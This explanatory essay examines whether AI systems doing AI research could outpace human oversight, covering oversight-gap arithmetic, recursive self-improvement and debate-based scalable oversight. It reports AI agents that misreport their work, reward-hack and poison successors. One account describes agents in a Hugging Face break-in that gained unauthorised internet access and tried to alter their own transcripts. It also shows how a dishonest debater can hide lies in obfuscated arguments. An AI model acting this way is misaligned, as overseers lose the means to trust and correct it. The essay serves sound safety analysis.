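# Superhuman AI research ability and the limits of human oversight

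## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI research and development is the work of building AI systems: choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, writing code, training models and analysing the results. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and their share of the other work is growing. Some researchers and AI developers argue that this trend leads to people losing control of AI once AI systems do AI research, including research on making AI safe, so fast and so well that the people in charge can't check it.

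The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come to do most AI research and development.
2. They produce more work than people can check, or work too difficult for people to check, or both.
3. Developers rely on the work anyway.
4. Faults that nobody noticed pass into the next generation of AI systems.
5. People can then no longer correct the course.

Most of these steps appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper presents the loss of control as a serious possibility and stresses how uncertain it is.

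### How the argument runs

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research projects with little or no human help. Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before it takes over most other work, because AI research is mostly digital and much of it comes with clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows best, and a company that automates its research gains a large advantage over its rivals. Today's systems are not yet automated researchers. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, and people have to step in.

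Once AI does most of the research, there may be too much of it for humans to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything beyond an expert's understanding. A reviewer who could follow any single experiment still cannot follow ten thousand. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a small first-hand account of researchers who ran AI agents in their own fields and got results faster than they could review them. This was an inconvenience for them, but the paper says that in AI development it would mean developers no longer fully understand the current state of their technology.

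The older worry is that AI systems' work may be too difficult for people to judge. Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger system, usually with AI help. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions, which describe slightly different problems. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors wrote about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, where the problem is that supervisors have too little time. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and co-authors wrote about supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills, a problem that more time might not solve.

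The argument's next step, from unchecked work to reliance on that work, depends on what developers do. A company can choose not to use a result it cannot check, and if every company did so, the argument would go no further. The argument's proponents expect review to become a formality instead. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes research in which people kept the authority to decide, but each decision came to depend on a chain of agents' work too long for one person to inspect closely. The paper warns that people may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes". Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless.

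An AI system that helps write training code or build datasets can pass its faults on to the model being trained. Some would be plain errors, such as a misread requirement. Others would come from reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by means its designers did not want. The most serious case is a misaligned system, one that pursues something other than what its developers intend. Chan and colleagues warn that such a system could "poison" the development of its successors. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, removing a flaw from a trained model means training it again. The developers may also never detect the flaw.

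The final step is the hardest to support. Developers can retrain a faulty model or go back to an earlier version, so the loss would be permanent only if people had also lost the means of repair. Chan and colleagues argue that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose both the chances to find problems and the expertise to fix them. Recursive self-improvement could also leave less time for repair. It happens when AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. If each model arrives sooner than the last, there is less time to verify it before it helps to build the next, as the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* These are reasons to think that correction would get harder, but they do not establish at what point it would become impossible.

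### Speed and quality

"Faster and better" combines two properties, and an AI system can be faster than people without being better. On software tasks that they complete successfully, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agents take fewer actions, often write code in one go where a person would revise it, and need to look up fewer things. This doesn't make their work better than a person's, because a skilled professional could have done the same task and can judge the answer, given the time.

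When AI agents produce more work than a team has time to review, the team can hire reviewers, check a sample or slow the agents down. A system that is better than people at research is hard to oversee even if it works slowly. It could produce one result a month in unfamiliar mathematics that no reviewer in the company could check, and hiring more people with the same training would not help.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research as a whole advances with AI help than it would with human researchers alone, so a multiplier of 2 means two years of progress in one. Humans can remain firmly in control even when the multiplier is high. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as relayed by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that progress at Anthropic ran about twice as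 fast as a year earlier, with human researchers still in control and AI serving largely as their assistant.

### A narrower threshold than superintelligence

The argument about lost oversight does not require general superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged" as METR puts it, and Chan and colleagues think systems could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before they do so generally. If AI research is one of those domains, people could lose the ability to check that research while the same systems remained ordinary at running a business or conducting a negotiation.

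Chan and colleagues find this unevenness partly reassuring because it would give society more time to respond. It is less reassuring if the narrow domain is AI research itself, since that research produces every later system.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought distinguishes the full automation of AI research from an intelligence explosion, in which progress then accelerates until it reaches superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) explains that METR's findings at Anthropic moved him strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments may still hold progress back. The oversight argument does not depend on an explosion, because even if progress stayed steady after automation, people could still be relying on work they had no way to check.

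A doubter can reply that AI research is not a narrow skill. It requires research taste, meaning judgement about which problems are worth pursuing and which results to trust, and a system with excellent taste might already be close to general ability. The evidence on taste is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. But when METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

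### Capabilities research and alignment research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. The claim concerns both because human alignment researchers could still inspect each new system if AI took over only capabilities research, though they would have to keep up with systems arriving much faster. If AI takes over alignment research as well, people may be unable to check the inspections either.

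Capabilities and alignment research also differ in how easily mistakes are noticed. Ground truth is an independent way to tell whether an answer is right, such as a passed test or a machine-checked proof. Much capabilities research has it, because researchers can check whether a new training method raises a score. Alignment research often lacks it, and a mistaken result there can look like good news. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. When an AI system tries to hide its misbehaviour, researchers struggle to tell whether safety is improving. If safety is harder to accelerate, automation could push capabilities ahead of the safeguards they require. The paper leaves the question open and recommends, among other things, that companies track how much AI speeds up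 each kind of research.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, has the most careful vocabulary for the problem. Alan Chan is its first author, as he is of the paper on an intelligence explosion that appeared six months later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Oversight is therefore incomplete if people understand the research but can't change it, or if they approve changes without understanding them.

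Human review, in which a person examines a piece of AI work before anyone relies on it, is only one part of human oversight. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar point about the category of work that Anthropic says its model Claude "leads". In this category, a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs, but the definition doesn't require that person to understand the work.

Chan and colleagues then distinguish four quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place, and it can fall below capacity because checking costs money or because people neglect it. The oversight gap is what remains:

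oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Suppose that a laboratory's agents produce 1,000 changes a week that need careful review. The staff have time to review 600 but review only 400, which leaves a gap of 600. Managers could close 200 of that gap at once by having staff use the time they have. Closing the other 400 would take more reviewers, better tools or fewer changes. Real oversight has no such simple unit, and Chan and colleagues do not try to set an absolute level of demand, because different actors weigh safety against cost and productivity differently. They ask only whether automation raises or lowers each quantity.

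Automating AI research can increase the need for oversight. Automated researchers work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions per week. They may also make more errors, because of limited ability, reward hacking or an outsider's tampering with their training data. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more, since the next model may be a bigger jump than any before it.

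Automation can also reduce the supply of oversight. Results may become harder to understand, and AI errors harder to notice. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot faults. Time pressure leads to careless decisions. This also matters for society, because a company with very few researchers would leave decisions about dangerous systems to very few people.

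Other effects would narrow the gap. AI can take over routine coding and leave researchers more time for oversight. Agents produce logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, which give an auditor more to examine than a human colleague would. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which people would not tolerate. AI tools may do some checking better or more cheaply than people can. More capable systems may also make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for oversight.

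Chan and colleagues offer these effects as possibilities and do not estimate their net effect. Volume rises as soon as a company runs more agents, whereas most of the narrowing effects require someone to spend time or money on checking. They note that the hours freed by automation could just as well go into capabilities research, which would further raise the demand for oversight. AI checkers help only as far as people can trust them, and the September paper by Chan and colleagues describes using them reliably as an unsolved challenge.

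Companies could measure some of this by reviewing AI-generated code and analyses and counting the defects at each level of oversight. They could also instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of their research environment and see how often their monitoring catches it. Bodkin and colleagues object that defect counts lag behind the problem, and that nobody has said at what value development should stop.

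### Where current systems stand

METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the best-known measure of what AI systems can do unaided. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR has skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. The professionals start each task with little background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might need less.

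On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

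Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can handle. METR concedes that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that AI performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The older tasks, on which the 16-hour figure rests, are scored automatically, so they are among the easiest kinds of work to check. A long horizon on them is evidence that AI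 can do a growing part of AI research, but not that people would be unable to check that research.

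## The arithmetic of review when research speeds up

### How much of the work people can check

When AI agents do research faster than people can check it, the share that people check depends on three quantities:

- *a* is the number of workdays that agents put in for each workday of human labour.
- *c* is the human time needed to check one unit of agent time.
- *s* is the share of their working time that people spend on checking.

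For each day that a person works, agents work *a* days. Checking all of that would take *a* × *c* days of human time, and people have only *s* days to give. The share of the work they check is therefore:

share checked = s / (a × c)

If the result is above 1, people have time to check everything.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation in mid-August. The other inputs below are invented: the values of *c* and *s*, and the eightfold growth in *a*.

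| Agent-workdays per human workday (*a*) | Human time to check one unit (*c*) | Share of human time spent checking (*s*) | Share of work checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 48% |
| 24.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% |
| 24.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% |

In the first row, people check about half of the agents' work. If the agents do eight times as much, people check about a sixteenth of it. Even if they spent all their time checking, they would cover only a fifth.

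Spending more time on review helps only up to a point, because *s* can never exceed 1. Raising *s* from 0.3 to 1 roughly triples the amount checked. If agent work keeps growing after that, the company has to hire more people, which lowers *a*, or make checking quicker, which lowers *c*. To check everything in the first row, a reviewer would have to get through an agent's eight-hour day in about 46 minutes, and in the second row, in less than six. The company could also check only a well-chosen sample, since a careful look at the riskiest 6% may be worth more than a quick look at half.

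The figure of 3.1 measures running time, which is a poor guide to how much work needs checking. An agent that works several times faster than a person can write more code in an hour than a colleague would in a morning, which would push *c* above 0.2. But if the agent spends that hour watching a training run, there may be almost nothing to review. *c* could also rise or fall as AI improves. If *c* doubled while *a* grew eightfold, the share checked would drop to 3%.

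### Amdahl's law

Slow human work also limits how fast a project can go, as described by Amdahl's law. The law was originally about computers. When a task is divided among many processors, the part that cannot be divided limits how much faster the whole task can get. The same reasoning applies to research that people and AI systems share.

Let *h* be the fraction of the original work that people must still do at human speed, and let AI do the rest *k* times faster. Then:

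speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and people must still do 10 days of that work at their old pace. If AI does the other 90 days of work in one day, the project takes 11 days and goes about nine times faster. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can't go more than 10 times faster. In general, if people must do a fraction *h* of the work at their old pace, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, however fast the AI is.

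A forecast that research will go 25 times faster implies that people will do at most 4% of the original work. That 4% has to cover everything they still do at their own pace, including choosing problems, judging results and approving the next step.

OpenAI expects a similar pattern in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

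Amdahl's law applies to steps that have to wait for one another. If people can review one experiment while agents run the next, the review doesn't delay anything. But the agents are then building on a result nobody has approved, and if the reviewer finds a fault, the developers may have to redo everything that depended on that result.

### Waiting for review or skipping it

Suppose a company uses nothing until a person has checked it. With the invented values above, people check *s*/*c* = 1.5 agent-workdays of output for each day they work. Running eight times as many agents doesn't change that rate, so the extra work sits unused in a queue until someone checks it.

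So slow review first delays research. Control weakens only if developers stop waiting for it.

Skipping review becomes more tempting as the number of agents grows. A company that waits for review leaves about half of its agents' work unused when *a* is 3.1, and about 94% when *a* is 24.8. A competitor that skips review could use all of its agents' work, including the errors.

Developers do sometimes wait. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, whose share of computing power fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. OpenAI was waiting for safeguards, not for people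 to review a backlog of results. Still, the episode shows that a developer can stop one line of work if it accepts some loss. It also shows that the freed computing power soon goes to other research, which produces more work to check.

Waiting for review protects a company only if the agents can do no harm in the meantime. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Because the agents did this while they were running, requiring human approval before anyone used their results would not have prevented it.

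### The feedback loop

The example treats the growth in agent work as a single jump. Recursive self-improvement would be a feedback loop, so *a* could rise quickly and keep rising.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could become. They calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power for its models to produce about 10 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including what now serves customers.

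Even at the bottom of that range, there would be far more work than people could review. If a company with 2,000 researchers ran the equivalent of 2 million more, *a* would be 1,000. With *c* and *s* unchanged, people would check 0.15% of the work.

### Returns to research effort

A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because research tends to get harder. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to offset both effects.

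Economists measure the balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. If doubling the research input doubles the quality of the software, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples the quality, *r* is 2. Software here includes the algorithms, data and methods used to build AI, but not the chips.

Chan and colleagues show how *r* governs the loop. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, λ the response of progress to more research labour, and β the rate at which progress gets harder as *A* rises. Suppose AI does all the research and the effective number of automated researchers grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to:

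A^(λ − β)

If the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if *r* is below 1, it slows down. The ratio can't stay above 1 forever, because AI will eventually reach physical and computational limits.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The uncertainty is large, and only the language-model estimate has a 90% interval entirely above 1 (about 1.1 to 3.2).

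Chan and colleagues build a projection on these estimates. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

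On these figures, the ninth doubling would take about two weeks. A month-long safety review would fit easily into the first doubling, but by the ninth, software quality would double about twice during a review of the same length. The company could still wait for the review to finish, but it would give up far more progress for each month of waiting than before.

The projection holds only if AI research is fully automated, *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress. Ho and Whitfill doubt that their estimates are reliable enough to support it. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as a design feature borrowed from computer vision. They also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate. Economists developed this kind of model for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that multiplies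 within months.

Computing power is the largest problem for the projection. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 apply when all research inputs grow together, but an AI company that automates its research may gain researchers much faster than chips. In a simple model that allows for this, Ho and Whitfill cut every estimate to a third of its value, which puts all of them below 1. Chan and colleagues leave computing limits out of their projection for simplicity. The same estimates can therefore support either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how heavily research relies on extra chips.

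There are also reasons to think the true value of *r* is higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. They also treat a better AI system as equivalent to more AI systems. A million mediocre researchers may not replace one exceptional researcher, so gains in ability could matter more than these estimates imply.

The speed of progress alone may not show when AI improvements have started to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of each small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's model, a company can pass that point before anyone can see progress accelerating, and progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as more spending on chips. Developers who plan to strengthen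 review once progress visibly accelerates might therefore start too late.

### Experiments, training runs and tasks that resist automation

Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which takes computing power. By one estimate, experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

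Some economists model research with a formula in which labour and computing power can only partly replace each other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a version in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and computing power carry equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. A ρ of −0.2 gives 2^5, or 32. This ceiling would stop progress from accelerating without limit, but reviewers could still face about thirty years of progress in one year.

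Nobody has a reliable value for ρ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour and computing power replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A later paper they both co-wrote calls the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say much depends on whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power is a much weaker limit. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives some support to those who doubt a software-only explosion, because it finds that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also need the most computing power to find and test.

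The usual reply is that better researchers waste less computing power. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that faster and smarter researchers would get more from the same chips, and that many small gains would compound into a takeoff of about a year. The scenario's team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. This is evidence against a complete bottleneck, but reaching superintelligence in a year would take much larger gains, which would have to come from compounding.

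History also counts against a very strict limit on progress. The ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude, and a shortage of either has yet to halt progress. This evidence is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, because those grow more expensive as the models grow. Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, although that feedback loop is slower than one based on software improvements.

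Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace. AI systems can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and coding, where they can quickly check whether an answer works. AI research offers some of this quick feedback, and biology offers much less.

Extra researchers can't speed up some steps, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. The projection's ninth doubling takes two weeks, which is too short for such a run. The gains would have to come from repeatedly improving an existing model, or from training methods efficient enough to shorten the run. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

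Tasks that AI can't yet do can also limit the speed of research. *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay, points out that the *AI 2027* forecast depends on coding agents becoming research agents with a better understanding of experiments. If that takes a long time, the whole process stays slow because of Amdahl's law. The reply is that *h* need not stay fixed, since each new system may take over some of the tasks that the last one couldn't do. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and co-authors in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much those tasks will matter.

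### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate how close the loop is to keeping itself going. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without more people, more chips or any other outside help. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is above 1:

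return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been tripling each year. They set the third at about 6.5, based on the relation between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The second number must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

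The real figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Labour is also only one input to research, so even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research as a whole.

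This is good evidence against a self-sustaining loop over that period as a whole, but the gap between the two percentages is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still triple, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. The threshold could also be higher, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

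The 9% is also an average over about two years. Chan and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

If the loop takes hold, it may do so in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as in redesigning the model's architecture. Progress could then stall on the work that takes the most effort to verify.

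Reviewers can fall behind even if *r* is well below 1, because a company raises *a* when it buys more chips and runs more agents. A slow loop would give developers more time to improve their tools and train reviewers, and each new model would be a smaller improvement on the one before.

### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, the car and the internet and reject the view that it is a sudden break with the past, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Such technologies take a long time to change an economy because organisations have to rebuild their work around them.

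This argument may be weakest in AI research, because the companies that build AI are also its first users and don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change their procedures. Measured by running time, OpenAI's agents did less work than its researchers until June 2026, but about three times as much by mid-August. But fast adoption of agents inside a laboratory doesn't speed up experiments or training runs, and the rest of the economy still has to learn how to use the results.

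Narayanan and Kapoor also expect supervising AI to become the main human job, which would move *s* towards 1 in the formula. With 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday and a *c* of 0.2, people could check everything in 62% of their time and use the rest to decide what the agents should do next. With eight times as much agent work, they would have to check an agent's full day in about 19 minutes, even if they did nothing else. Better tools might make that possible. Otherwise the company would have to run fewer agents, which it can do now if it accepts slower research.

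## Whether research is easier to check than to do

If checking research takes far less effort than doing it, a reviewer with 19 minutes for an agent's full day of work could still keep up. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the argument about lost oversight. If it holds, supervisors can be less capable than the systems they supervise, as long as they can recognise good work.

Some problems are clearly easier to check than to solve. To find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, a person might try dividing by each prime in turn and succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Anyone who has the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. A mathematical proof may take years to find but an afternoon to read, and a computer can check every step if the author writes it in a formal language. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which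 it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are outside P, though nobody has proved it.

How much easier research is to check than to do depends on the claim. Once someone finds a serious bug in a program, a reviewer can confirm it in minutes. Confirming that the program has no serious bugs is much harder, because there is no single thing to look at. Safety claims are usually of the second kind, since developers want to know that a model won't deceive them in any situation, including ones they haven't tried.

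### Leike's argument and OpenAI's 2023 plan

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, applied the argument to alignment research in 2022. He pointed out that it is easier to tell who won a game than to win it, and that reviewing a paper takes much less effort than writing one, even though peer review is unreliable. He proposed building AI systems that do alignment research and having people check the results with AI help.

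OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023. It set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power (Lermen, 2026, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*). Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the project, called Superalignment. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

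The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. OpenAI's plan ended before it could show whether people can check an automated researcher's work. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. He moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote a 2026 report on a trial of automated alignment researchers.

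Leike's comparison with peer review is mainly about effort. A reviewer can spend a day on a paper that took six months to produce, but may miss a serious flaw. To answer the argument that humans would lose oversight, checking has to be reliable as well as take little effort.

### How debate works

Debate is an attempt to make checking reliable when the judge is weaker than the systems being judged. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game:

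1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems get better at making their case and exposing flaws in the other's.

After training, a system can simply answer questions without holding a debate each time.

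*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to some software, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a library of shared code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live software uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check the version, without understanding the whole change.

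Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate most of the moves, but can count the score at the end and see who won.

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a million and gives separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They then split it the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

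### What the theorems prove and assume

To work out how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The range of questions it can settle depends on how much the debaters tell it:

| What the judge receives | When the answer to question *q* is yes | Problems it can settle |
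|---|---|---|
| The question alone | *H*(*q*) is true | P |
| One proposed answer, *x* | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true | NP |
| An answer and a rebuttal, *y* | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y* | Σ₂P |
| A debate of polynomial length | The side arguing for yes can win whatever its opponent says | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP. In theory, then, a judge of modest ability can settle questions it could never work through alone.

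The debate theorem assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never gets the final step wrong, so it doesn't predict how real systems will behave. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only". People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. An argument may also depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand, or on many weak pieces of evidence that a single line of argument can't settle. Training could go in circles if both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again. Experiments with language models as debaters and judges have shown some positive signs.

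The assumption of unlimited computing power also hid a flaw, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that neither side can answer. For example, the question might be whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, because that would mean factoring the number, and some widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

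An AI system could defend a flawed safety claim in the same way, by resting it on a thousand smaller claims about a model's behaviour. A reviewer might have good reason to think that one of them is false but be unable to tell which.

### What later work repaired

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power instead of the unlimited amount needed before, even against an opponent with no limits. In the simplest version, one system writes out its whole argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets.

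The method also allows for questions on which people disagree. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree. If its opponent objects, human raters judge only that decision, and the objection succeeds if their verdicts differ too much from the prediction.

The drawback is that the system has to write an argument that a person could check in full with enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when no such argument exists, the case that matters most for work beyond human understanding. They also leave open what happens when the judges are wrong about some questions.

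Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that part and eventually ends with a human judgement.

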